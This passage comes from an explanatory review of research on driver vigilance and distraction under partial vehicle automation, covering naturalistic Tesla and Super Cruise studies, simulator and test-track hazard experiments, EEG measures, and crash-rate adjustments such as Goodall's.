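The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (2023) describes a larger project that included a way around this problem. Researchers at the University of Utah lent 30 commuters a car with partial automation for six to eight weeks. On one randomly chosen day each week, they told the driver to leave the system off. This let them compare automated driving both with stretches the driver had chosen to drive manually and with days when the driver had no choice. The people who coded the video put tape over the part of the monitor that showed whether the automation was on, so their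 expectations could not influence their judgments.

With automation on, the drivers did more things unrelated to driving than during the stretches they had chosen to drive by hand. When the researchers compared automated driving with manual driving on the assigned days instead, they found no significant difference. Signs of fatigue and fidgeting followed the same pattern. Only radio listening was more common with automation than in both kinds of manual driving. The drivers also used automation less when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving harder, which would bias an ordinary naturalistic comparison.

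In another Utah result that bears on the Volvo studies, phone use rose week by week whether or not the automation was on. People who borrow an unfamiliar car probably drive more carefully at first and then return to their habits. This could explain some of the increase that Reagan's team saw, and two of the three Volvo groups did become more distracted when driving by hand.

The Utah study's thirty drivers may have been too few to detect a moderate difference, and its coders recorded activities, not glances, so a driver who gazed out of the side window would have counted as fully attentive. Still, it is the only study here in which drivers didn't choose when to automate, and without that choice most of the apparent effect disappeared. That should lower our confidence that partial automation itself causes the extra multitasking in the other studies.

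### Two readings of the same reminders

The Tesla Model 3 study by Mueller and colleagues measured something else, the car's own attention reminders. The 14 drivers had never used partial automation before. In a month they covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 reminders, 72 of which escalated beyond the first stage. Mueller and colleagues published the final version in the journal *Transportation Research Part F* in May 2025. The 2024 preprint gives these estimated rates per 1,000 Autopilot miles, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

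| Week | First-stage reminders | Escalated reminders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 (158–435) | 4.2 (1.3–13.3) |
| 2 | 284 (171–470) | 2.5 (0.7–8.1) |
| 3 | 328 (198–543) | 2.1 (0.6–7.4) |
| 4 | 331 (200–547) | 1.5 (0.4–5.2) |

The share of reminders that escalated fell from about one in 63 in the first week to about one in 220 by the fourth. A carmaker could argue that drivers had learned to respond to the first flash of light, as the designers intended. But by the fourth week drivers were also setting off a first-stage reminder every three miles, 26 percent more often than at the start, which a critic could take as a sign that they had learned how long they could ignore the car before getting a reminder.

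IIHS gave both readings in one announcement. Its headline was about drivers skirting limits, while Alexandra Mueller, the lead author, called escalating reminders "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior". The readings are compatible because the headline is about what drivers do before a reminder, while Mueller was describing what they do after it.

Video from around the reminders mostly supports the critic. The researchers looked at first-stage reminders and the ten seconds before and after them. Between the first week and the fourth, the share of that time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Glances away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points, as did time spent on activities unrelated to driving. Drivers who let go again after a reminder did so about a second sooner. The evidence that they responded faster is mixed. First-stage reminders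 became nearly half a second shorter, but drivers with both hands off the wheel took 2.8 seconds to put one back in both the first week and the fourth.

The reminders were meant to check that drivers were attentive, but they also drew drivers' eyes off the road, a drawback that neither side tends to mention. Drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56 percent during it, because they looked at the central display where it had appeared. Reminders came every three miles, so they regularly distracted drivers who had been paying attention.

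The study can't show that drivers attended less than they would have when driving manually, since the car gives no such reminders in manual driving. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't show how drivers behaved for most of each trip, because they examined only the periods around reminders. The 2019 team had the opposite bias, because it sampled moments when drivers did something, while Mueller's team sampled moments when they had failed to do something. We can't tell from either sample what share of ordinary Autopilot driving was attentive.

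Video problems narrowed the sample further. Glance data were missing for 1,229 of the 3,786 first-stage reminders, about a third, and for 42 of the 72 that escalated, partly because of darkness and dark sunglasses. Night driving differs from day driving, so the missing third may not resemble the rest. The researchers found that including partly coded episodes made no substantial difference to the patterns.

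IIHS paid for the analysis and also rates carmakers on safeguards like these, so a finding that safeguards matter suits it. The MIT consortium paid for the recordings. The study has ties to companies, as the 2019 paper did, so the same caution applies.

### How much 3,858 reminders can tell us

Nearly four thousand observations sounds like plenty, but they came from 14 people, so they are clustered just as the 2019 team's tricky situations were. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this:

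effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of observations, *m* is the average number per driver, and *ρ* (rho) is the within-driver correlation. This correlation is 0 if two reminders from the same driver are no more alike than two from different drivers, and 1 if all of a driver's reminders are identical.

The 14 drivers averaged about 276 reminders each. If we assume a within-driver correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 275 × 0.1, or about 28.5. Dividing the 3,858 reminders by 28.5 gives about 136, so they carry about as much information as single reminders from 136 different drivers.

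The 0.1 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Within-driver correlation | Effective number of reminders |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,030 |
| 0.05 | 262 |
| 0.1 | 136 |
| 0.3 | 46 |

Recording the same drivers for longer would barely have helped. As *m* grows, the effective number approaches an upper limit equal to the number of drivers divided by *ρ*, which is 14/0.1, or 140. Recording another 14 drivers for a month would have doubled the effective number.

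Even 136 is too high, because the formula assumes that every driver contributes about the same number of reminders. The number per driver varied widely, with a standard deviation of 381, larger than the mean. A common adjustment for unequal groups multiplies *m* by one plus the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, which lowers the effective number to about 48.

This affects the finding that drivers already had a hand on the wheel in 52 percent of first-stage reminders. Treating every reminder as independent gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The margin rises to about 8 points with an effective sample size of 136, and to about 14 with 48. The figure is therefore too uncertain to report as "52 percent", though "around half" is a fair summary.

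The 2019 paper does no better by this standard. With the same assumed correlation, its 8,729 tricky situations from 21 cars are equivalent to about 206 independent ones. The paper recorded no late responses, but the highest rate consistent with that result rises from 0.034 percent to about 1.5 percent.

Clustering is less of a problem for comparisons between weeks, because each driver is compared with himself or herself. Mueller and colleagues also used a statistical model that accounted for differences in how many reminders each driver set off, but they assumed that all 14 drivers changed in the same way from week to week. If some drivers improved while others got worse, which seems likely, the rise in first-stage reminders is more uncertain than the published interval of 15 to 38 percent implies.

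The data on escalated reminders are the least reliable, because one driver caused 12 of the 16 that ended in a lockout. Three others caused the remaining four, and ten drivers had none. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but this may largely reflect one very inattentive driver becoming somewhat more attentive, rather than steady learning across the group. That driver still tried to switch Autopilot back on after three of the lockouts, once within two seconds.

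The increase in first-stage reminders is better supported because another team found something similar. Among the Utah drivers who got any warnings, warnings also became more frequent over the weeks, in cars from several makers. This separate finding is stronger evidence than many more reminders from the same 14 people would have been.

### What drivers say about themselves

Surveys reach far more people than camera studies do. For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed about 200 regular users each of General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot. All three groups said they were more likely to do things unrelated to driving with the system on. According to Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022), 53 percent of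 Super Cruise users, 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

These answers are self-reports rather than measurements of behaviour, but drivers have little reason to invent bad habits, so if anything the answers probably understate the problem. The gap between brands is also a reason not to treat partial automation as a single product. It may come from how the systems work, how companies market them or who buys them, and a survey can't easily separate those causes.

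*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed interviews with 103 users of Autopilot and Tesla's more ambitious Full Self-Driving Beta, and found that drivers followed the safety instructions inconsistently. An earlier analysis of the interviews had reported that some drivers watched the road like passengers and some even slept. The interviewers had recruited on Tesla forums and social media, including Tesla Motors Club. Niedermeyer thought the 2019 study had drawn drivers eager to look careful from the same kind of place. The enthusiasts in these interviews still admitted to behaving badly, but they may behave better when they know a camera is on them.

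For *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 Australian drivers, who described paying less attention to driving and getting used to the car's warnings. The study is weaker evidence about partial automation in particular because it covered everything from reversing cameras to lane keeping, most participants drove mainly in cities, and some had hardly used the systems in their cars.

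### Whether this contradicts the 2019 finding

The two sets of results mostly concern different questions. The 2019 team asked whether drivers who took over in a tricky situation did so in time. Later researchers asked how much drivers looked away, let go of the wheel or did other things, and none counted the hazards drivers missed.

The recordings of 16 Tesla owners show how both findings could be right about the same trip. Their attention dropped when Autopilot came on, stayed low while it was running, and recovered as they approached a takeover. Annotators who watch only takeovers will see drivers close to their most attentive and miss the glances at the centre screen and the hands in laps that researchers see when they watch the miles in between.

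Mueller's findings conflict with the broader claim that people drew from the 2019 paper, that drivers using Autopilot stay vigilant in general. They may also conflict with its idea of functional vigilance, which credits drivers for choosing well when to supervise. A driver who looks at a phone on an empty road and puts it away before a junction is choosing well, but one who looks at it until the light flashes, nudges the wheel and goes back to it is going by the car's timer. Mueller's drivers seem to have drifted towards the second habit, but the team did not analyse how demanding the road was at those moments, so some of them may have been choosing well.

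One study from the MIT programme came closer to testing how drivers respond. Fourteen people each borrowed a Cadillac with Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving on mapped highways and monitors the driver with a camera. Over 5,514 miles, the system handed back control 265 times. Because the car started these takeovers, the sample could include episodes in which the driver had noticed nothing, which avoids the main flaw in the 2019 sample.

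In the ten seconds before the system handed back control, drivers had both hands off the wheel 78 percent of the time, but 80 percent of their glances were on the road. They took over the steering in 2.4 seconds on average with their hands off and 1.8 seconds with at least one hand on. Afterwards they looked at the road less because they were checking the instruments to find out what had happened, and their glance pattern started returning to normal after about six seconds.

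The drivers did respond, though a little more slowly when their hands were free. But the car had alerted them to a problem, and most of the time it kept controlling its speed. A car gives no alert for a stopped lorry that its sensors have missed. To find out how often drivers miss such hazards too, researchers need a record of every hazard, including those nobody reacted to, and the surest way to get one is to stage the hazards.

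## Simulator, test-track and on-road experiments

A researcher who stages the hazards knows how many there were and when each one appeared. The researcher can therefore calculate what share drivers missed and how long they took to respond to the rest.

Experimenters can also decide who drives with the automation on, and when, so they don't have to worry that drivers saved it for easy roads. If they randomly assign people to drive with or without it, or have every driver do both on the same road, the automation is the most likely cause of any difference.

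Few experiments both stage hazards and compare automated with manual driving. Some of the best-known only staged hazards, and others only made the comparison. All of them are also somewhat unrealistic, because participants know that someone is watching and that nobody means to let them get hurt.

### Missed hazards in a simulator

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people watch for hazards in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. Drivers missed more hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on. They caught 30 percent fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). The drivers also found the task demanding and stressful.

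The team soon ran a follow-up with 60 drivers, mostly students. The simulated car travelled at 60 miles an hour along a straight rural road in fog, past cars that had stopped at junctions. About 95 percent had stopped safely. The rest stuck out 15 inches into the driver's lane, and the driver had to press a button for each one. Each stopped car came into view 175 feet ahead and vanished a third of a second later, at 146 feet. Half the participants passed a stopped car every two seconds, and the other half every four.

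Drivers did worse when the cars came faster and when they couldn't predict which side the next one would be on. Between the first ten minutes and the last, detection fell by 6 percent in the easiest version and 20 percent in the hardest, but the difference between these declines was not statistically significant. Most of the drop came between the first ten minutes and the second. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reported a best result of about 88 percent for the first ten minutes, so even fresh drivers missed roughly one hazard in eight.

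False alarms fell as well, which suggests drivers had become more reluctant to press the button. Sensitivity also declined, though not as much, so reluctance can't be the whole explanation.

Greenlee and his colleagues concluded that watching for hazards overloads people. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, from the Technical University of Munich, starts from the opposite concern that drivers tire because they have too little to do. An overloaded driver needs less to watch, while a bored one may need more. A task with up to 30 cars a minute is a poor guide to which problem dominates on an empty motorway.

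In the Rice announcement, Greenlee said that the driver must stay alert and that the research "clearly shows that is not happening". That goes too far. People doing this particular task missed more hazards over time, but the follow-up had no manual-driving group, and manual drivers might have declined too. The team recommended that comparison and later made it in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee and colleagues, 2024).

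### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, used a real car and physical obstacles. The lead author worked for Volvo, as did all 106 drivers. Each driver spent half an hour on a test track in a Volvo that followed another car at about 43 miles an hour, using special software that drove almost perfectly. Then the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the driver about three seconds to react. Drivers could also have seen the obstacle earlier, from a bend 14 seconds before they reached it.

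For the first 30 drivers, the car braked by itself. The researchers told them they would ride in a "self-driving car" but should supervise it, and gave them no attention reminders. Eleven of them took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and the longest stretch lasted 39.6 seconds. One driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared, and only six drivers steered to avoid it.

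The other 76 got attention reminders and better instructions. Sixteen read a short manual, and 60 had training that warned them the car would not detect some objects in the road. This time the car did not brake. The reminders kept drivers looking ahead, but 21 of the 76 (28 percent) hit the obstacle.

Each driver faced the obstacle once, so clustering doesn't inflate the sample size as it did in the naturalistic studies. The 95 percent interval around the 28 percent runs from about 19 to 39 percent, and even the low end would mean that many drivers fail to act on an obstacle in front of them.

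Victor's team concluded that these drivers had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't. However, the researchers collected these ratings after the event, when drivers who had crashed had a reason to say they had trusted the car.

The team's summary, that drivers crashed with their eyes on the obstacle, also needs some qualification. Among the 60 drivers with the fullest training, 6 of the 16 who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who didn't crash. Looking away was still associated with crashing, but the experiment showed that looking at the road was not enough to prevent a crash.

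Nine of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, as did 7 of the 30 who didn't have to. With groups this small, the results fit anything from a 16-percentage-point reduction in the crash rate to a 29-point increase, so they don't show that keeping hands on the wheel is useless.

The biggest omission is again a comparison with manual driving. Some people would have hit a bag that appeared from behind a swerving car even if they had been steering, so we can't attribute the whole 28 percent to automation. A few may also have crashed because crashing seemed harmless. Of the first five drivers to hit the bag, two said they had decided not to intervene, and some pointed out that it was a controlled test.

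*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator experiment, does include the manual comparison. Drivers using partial automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than manual drivers and had less time left before a collision. The researchers found no consistent difference in how soon drivers first looked at the hazards. They discounted the one significant result on that measure as possibly due to chance, because drivers had looked before the two versions of the event differed. Drivers using automation seem to have seen the hazards about as early as manual drivers but acted on them later, as Victor's explanation would also predict.

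Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, offer some reassurance about glances away from the road. Participants did visual tasks of various lengths and then saw a road scene. How long they had looked away made no difference to how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard. But they only had to press a button, not decide whether the car would brake, which is the judgment Victor's drivers got wrong. The result also does not cover hazards that arrive while the driver is still looking down.

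### Response times on real highways

David Strayer's group at the University of Utah has tested drivers in ordinary traffic, where staging a collision would be unethical. The group has instead timed how quickly drivers press a button when they feel a small motor buzz against their arm. The response time is supposed to indicate how much attention the driver has to spare.

In *80 MPH and out-of-the-loop*, Biondi, Lohani and colleagues (2018) had 22 people drive a Tesla along a quiet Utah highway, one way by hand and the other on Autopilot. Drivers took 1,068 milliseconds to respond on Autopilot and 879 by hand. Their hearts beat slightly slower on Autopilot, at 72 beats a minute versus 75, though only 12 drivers had usable heart data. The team concluded that the drivers were under-aroused, and mentioned videos of people yawning and struggling to keep their eyes open.

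The 30 Utah commuters who borrowed cars for six to eight weeks also took a buzzer test before and after that period. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, report these average response times in milliseconds:

| Road and session | By hand | Partial automation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, busy highway, before | 431 | 476 | 45 |
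| Straight, busy highway, after | 419 | 439 | 20 |
| Winding mountain highway, before | 435 | 483 | 48 |
| Winding mountain highway, after | 434 | 479 | 45 |

Drivers again responded more slowly with automation on, but the group now drew nearly the opposite conclusion. It took slow responses to the buzzer as a sign that drivers were giving more attention to the road. After several weeks, the slowdown on the straight highway was smaller, which the group took to mean that experienced users were giving less attention to the road there. On Biondi's reading, the same results would mean that automation made drivers less alert and that practice made them more alert again.

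Each interpretation could be right for its own drive. Biondi's drivers had a long, quiet road and five minutes between buzzes, which could easily make someone drowsy, while the commuters felt a buzz every three to five seconds. A slow response can come from a busy driver or a sleepy one, and researchers can't tell which from the response time alone. *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* (Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, 2024) still described the method as unproven for tracking vigilance in partially automated cars on real roads.

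The evidence for the change with practice is also weaker than it looks. The analysis used about 60,000 buzzes from only 30 drivers, and its model overstated the certainty of the results by allowing drivers to differ in their general speed but not in how automation affected them. Even with this model, the evidence that the change depended on the type of road had a *p* value of 0.02, and it might not hold up under a more cautious one.

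### Brain activity, and what a null result rules out

The same group used electrodes on the scalp to look for signs of inattention in the brain's electrical activity. Theta waves, which are slow and strongest towards the front of the head, tend to increase with mental effort. Alpha waves, at the back of the head, tend to increase when people attend less to what they see, and rise sharply when people close their eyes. If automation lets people's minds wander, alpha waves should increase.

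McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues (2023), in *This is your brain on autopilot*, tested 71 people new to partial automation in four kinds of car, on two highways. They found no detectable difference between automated and manual driving in either brain rhythm. Because failing to find a difference is weak evidence by itself, they also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit a specified range of effects. These favoured no effect. McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2024), in *This is your brain on autopilot 2.0*, tested whether the result would hold for the 30 commuters once the novelty had worn off. They still found no difference after several weeks of daily use.

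These studies are evidence against the idea that drivers mentally disengage as soon as the car starts steering. How much else they rule out depends on how small an effect their measurements could detect.

The 2023 report of the commuter study allows a rough estimate. Alpha power averaged 1.74 units during driving. It differed by 0.10 between the two highways, and the test statistic for that difference (χ² = 3.87) implies a standard error of

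0.10 / √3.87 ≈ 0.05

The comparison between automated and manual driving used the same drivers and about as many recordings, so its standard error should be similar. Automation could then have raised average alpha by up to about 0.12 units without the study ruling it out. What that means for attention depends on what an inattentive driver's alpha looks like:

| Alpha during a lapse resembles that of | Alpha level | Extra share of the drive that lapses could fill |
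|---|---|---|
| Someone with eyes closed | 7.09 | About 2% |
| Someone in a parked car, answering the buzzer | 2.00 | Nearly half |

The study therefore makes it very unlikely that drivers were dozing for long. But for nearly half the drive, they could have been as visually disengaged as someone sitting in a car park. The researchers had used the parked condition to check their measure, and alpha did not differ significantly between that condition and driving (*p* = 0.23). A measure that can't clearly separate driving from sitting still is unlikely to detect slight mind-wandering. Brief lapses could also disappear in the average, though even one could be dangerous if there were a stopped lorry ahead. Ten three-second lapses would occupy only 2.5 percent of a 20-minute drive.

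Researchers also disagree about what alpha means in a driver. Li, Kambara and Koike (2025), in *Neural signatures of engagement in driving*, had people perform a driving task and then watch a replay of it. Alpha at the back of the head was higher when they were in control, perhaps because they were filtering out distractions. If both concentration and inattention can raise alpha, the two effects could cancel out and leave no difference. *Mind the road*, a simulator study, did find higher alpha and theta during partially automated driving than during manual driving, and attributed this to underload and mind-wandering.

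Real danger may explain why drivers on the highway stayed more engaged than those in the simulator. The test conditions may also have helped, since a researcher sat in the car and the commuters had a buzzer going off every few seconds. Mackworth's observers recovered after a single telephone call, so regular interruptions could plausibly keep a driver alert. Because the Utah researchers staged no hazards, they could not check whether drivers with normal brain activity would catch them.

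### Whether the laboratory creates the decrement

The psychologist Peter Hancock has questioned whether the vigilance decrement belongs in this debate. He argued in *In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) that the decrement is iatrogenic, meaning that psychologists created it, much as a medical treatment can cause an illness. They make people stare at something dull they would never choose to watch, then describe the result as a failing of human attention. Hancock preferred to describe it as a growth in "invigilance", a response to enforced monitoring, rather than a loss of capacity.

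In a 2014 experiment, Hancock and three colleagues moved observers through a realistic three-dimensional scene, and detection did not decline. That supports the view that crude displays are partly responsible for declines in detection. Greenlee's team replied that their own drivers had also moved through a three-dimensional scene, yet their detection had declined. These two experiments can't easily settle the disagreement because their tasks differed in more than realism. Greenlee's scene, with its fog and stream of near-identical grey cars, was also hardly a natural view from a windscreen.

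A more important reply is that partial automation also forces people to monitor. A car that steers itself but requires its owner to keep watching recreates much of Mackworth's experiment on the road. Hancock himself suggested that modern technical environments may produce new psychological phenomena of this sort. If he is right, the task is to blame rather than the driver, but drivers still miss hazards.

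Driving experiments are still only loosely comparable to laboratory vigilance tasks. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed experiments on driving vigilance and found that the tasks had little in common with those behind the classic vigilance decrement. They also found major differences between simulator and road studies in the instructions and conditions. Several of these differences affect how many hazards people miss, some raising the number and others lowering it.

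Hazards were far more common in Greenlee's simulator than on any real road, with 48 or 96 an hour in the follow-up study. People miss more signals when signals are rare, so this difference should make the simulator understate how often real drivers miss hazards. The lack of danger has the opposite effect, because missing a hazard in the simulator harms no one.

Signal detection theory shows how strong these two influences could be. An observer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should report a hazard when an impression exceeds the level

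*c* = *d*′/2 + ln(*β*)/*d*′

where

*β* = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here *c* is the distance above the average impression made by a non-hazard, in standard deviations, and *p* is the share of events that are hazards. If impressions follow the usual bell curve and sensitivity stays fixed at *d*′ = 3, the observer would detect these shares:

| Share of events that are hazards | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Hazards detected |
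|---|---|---|
| 10% (follow-up's practice drive) | 1 | 78% |
| 5.33% (follow-up's main drive) | 1 | 71% |
| 5.33% | 100 | 98% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 93% |

The first two rows apply directly to the follow-up, whose drivers practised with hazards almost twice as common as in the main drive. Learning that hazards had become rarer could have lowered an ideal observer's detection rate by seven percentage points, with no loss of sensitivity. The other rows use invented penalties for errors, and real people don't adjust this neatly. Still, these rows show that rarity and danger can each change the result by tens of points, so nobody can convert a simulator's miss rate into one for the road without knowing both. Danger also has to feel real to affect drivers, and it may not after a hundred uneventful commutes.

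Simulator findings about boredom are just as hard to apply to real driving. Greenlee's team took away participants' phones and watches and didn't tell them how long the drive would last. This probably made the session duller than an ordinary trip with the radio on. It also kept participants from turning to their phones, as many drivers in the naturalistic studies did when they had little to do. The simulator may therefore exaggerate the effect of tedium while leaving out what drivers do to relieve it.

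A forty-minute session without a break may overstate how much drivers' attention declines, because many motorway stretches are shorter and real drivers can pause their monitoring by taking back control. On the other hand, a single session can't show the complacency that builds over months. Victor's drivers came to trust a car within half an hour, but the car was unusually good and there was no other traffic.

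Comparisons within an experiment should transfer to everyday driving better than its raw miss rates. If drivers respond later with automation than without it in the same simulator, the lack of danger affects both conditions, though not necessarily equally. Studies that include manual driving are therefore more useful, even when their hazards are artificial.

### A dispute over control rooms

Researchers have had a similar argument about professional operators in nuclear power plants. It concerns the "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The theory is that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but leaves people worse off when it fails, because they have lost track of what is going on. Its main support is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues. Few of the 18 studies they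 analyzed involved real operators in complex workplaces.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the theory on licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The crews worked through realistic procedures with different amounts of automated help. With more automation, their awareness of the situation rose instead of falling as the theory predicts. They handled failures no worse, and the expected reduction in workload did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

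Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who are proponents of the theory, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their best objection is that the automation never failed. It helped operators follow procedures, while the fault was in the plant itself, where a valve would not close. Help that keeps working might well make it easier to deal with a broken valve. The equivalent in a car would be a tyre bursting while the automation steered perfectly. In Victor's test, by contrast, the automation failed to respond to the obstacle.

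Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of awareness, in which operators said which readings were important. An experienced operator could know that a valve's position mattered without knowing whether the valve was open. The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so nobody could check for the trade-off that gives the theory its name. The crews also reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given this little weight because performance had not suffered.

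The reply also pointed out that each condition had only eight crews. With eight crews, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in performance only if the drop is somewhat larger than its variation from crew to crew. The failure to find worse performance is therefore weak evidence that there was none. But a small sample doesn't easily explain why awareness went up, so for that result Wickens's side has to rely on its criticism of the measure.

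Both sides had positions to defend. Wickens and Onnasch had helped develop the theory, and Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued against models of this kind in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Wickens's side still conceded the main complaint, that the meta-analysis had too few professionals in realistic settings, and called the theory's relevance to such work an open question. Unlike reactor operators, ordinary drivers have no licence for supervising automation, no crew beside them and little or no practice with failures, so the laboratory volunteers may resemble drivers more closely than the operators do.

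## Crash records, insurance claims and official investigations

Crash records directly measure the harm that long glances and slow reactions might cause, but they are the hardest evidence to use. Crashes are rare, so even a study of many thousands of cars may include only a few dozen relevant crashes. Police officers often don't know what a driver was doing before a crash. Their reports also don't show whether the automation was on, as Goodall (2023) points out in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*. To get a crash rate, researchers must also divide the number of crashes by exposure, meaning the miles or hours of driving that produced them.

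In June 2021 NHTSA ordered carmakers to report serious crashes involving partial automation, but not the miles their cars had driven with it on. A year later, Teslas accounted for 273 of the reported crashes, or 69.6 percent, according to Streetsblog California's *Fed AV Crash Report Underscores How Little We Know About Robocar Safety* (2022). If Teslas had driven 90 percent of all the automated miles, they crashed about a quarter as often per mile as other makes; if 40 percent, more than three times as often. Nobody outside the companies knew which share was closer to the truth. NHTSA still doesn't collect the mileage, and a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) quotes the agency's warning that it has not adjusted the reports for "any measure of exposure".

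Calculating a fair crash rate takes a lot of work, as IIHS found when it studied cars that drive with nobody supervising. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the remaining 736 an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They kept only 22 percent, because federal rules had made the companies log even minor scrapes as crashes. They could calculate a rate for Waymo alone, because no other company published its mileage.

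### Adjusting Autopilot's crash rate for the road

Carmakers sometimes publish crash rates, and Tesla's made Autopilot look very safe. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, asked how much of this apparent advantage came from where people used Autopilot. He compared Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas whose drivers were steering, with only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking switched on.

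The two groups drove on very different roads. Goodall took the road mix from the 2019 MIT paper, in which 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 miles an hour or more, compared with 30 percent of manual miles. He treated these roads as freeways, where drivers crash less per mile because there are no junctions or oncoming traffic. To find out how much less, he used the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), a naturalistic study that recorded about 3,500 American drivers in their own cars from 2012 to 2014. Those drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off the freeway as on it.

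For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures gave 23.9 Autopilot crashes per 100 million miles. If *f* is the rate on freeways, and the rate elsewhere is 2.01 times as high, then

0.93*f* + 0.07 × 2.01*f* = 23.9

which makes *f* about 22.3. The SHRP 2 drivers did only 28 percent of their miles on freeways. With that mix, the Autopilot rate would have been

0.28*f* + 0.72 × 2.01*f* ≈ 38.6

The manual rate hardly moves, from 48.8 to 49.5, because those miles already had a fairly ordinary mix of roads. Averaged over the 11 quarters from July 2018 to March 2021, the crashes per 100 million miles were:

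| Adjustment | Autopilot | Active safety features only | Autopilot's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 48.7 | 43% |
| Road type | 44.6 | 49.4 | 10% |
| Road type and driver age | about 49.5 | about 54.8 | 10% |

Tesla owners were mostly middle-aged or older, and few were young drivers, who crash most. Adjusting for this raised the crash rates for both Autopilot and manual driving by about 11 percent. The adjustment doesn't affect the comparison between the two, since Goodall assumed the same owners for both, but it would matter when comparing Teslas with all American cars. Vehicle age would also matter in that comparison, because the average American car is much older than the average Tesla and has fewer modern safety features.

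The 10 percent figure averages quarters that varied widely. In the last quarter of 2019, the adjusted Autopilot rate was 9 percent higher than the manual rate, and in the next quarter it was 32 percent lower.

It also depends heavily on the figure of 2.01, which comes from serious and police-reportable crashes combined. Tesla counted only crashes that set off an airbag or another active restraint. Goodall thought the broader category was the closest match, but acknowledged that the match was uncertain. SHRP 2 drivers had 668 such crashes per 100 million miles and 27 with an airbag deployment. Tesla's manual rate of 48.7 is much nearer to the second. Repeating his calculation with other categories from the same data gives very different answers:

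| SHRP 2 crashes used for the adjustment | Rate off freeways relative to on them | Autopilot compared with manual |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployed | 0.9 | 47% lower |
| Severe, including airbag crashes | 1.8 | 15% lower |
| Severe and police-reportable (Goodall's choice) | 2.0 | 10% lower |
| All, including minor | 3.4 | 30% higher |

The first row relies on only about nine crashes, so it isn't a better estimate. But the spread makes Goodall's paper much stronger as a criticism of the raw 43 percent than as an estimate of the true difference. Tesla also revised its figures in January 2023, which changed the Autopilot rate for individual quarters by as much as 13 percent.

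Goodall could not adjust for some differences that probably make Autopilot look safer than it is. Drivers often switch it off to change lanes or leave the freeway, so some of the riskiest moments count as manual driving. They may also use it less in rain and snow.

### What insurers' researchers found

IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), use insurance claims and police reports, rather than a carmaker's own crash counts, to compare cars that have partial automation with similar cars that don't. The comparison is difficult because cars with partial automation usually have other equipment that prevents crashes.

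HLDI's results for Mazdas show how large this problem can be. In IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), cars with only automatic emergency braking had 13 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property than cars without it. Cars with the fullest package had 39 percent fewer. The fuller packages came on newer cars with better versions of the same braking system, so the whole difference can't be credited to the added features, let alone to the newest one.

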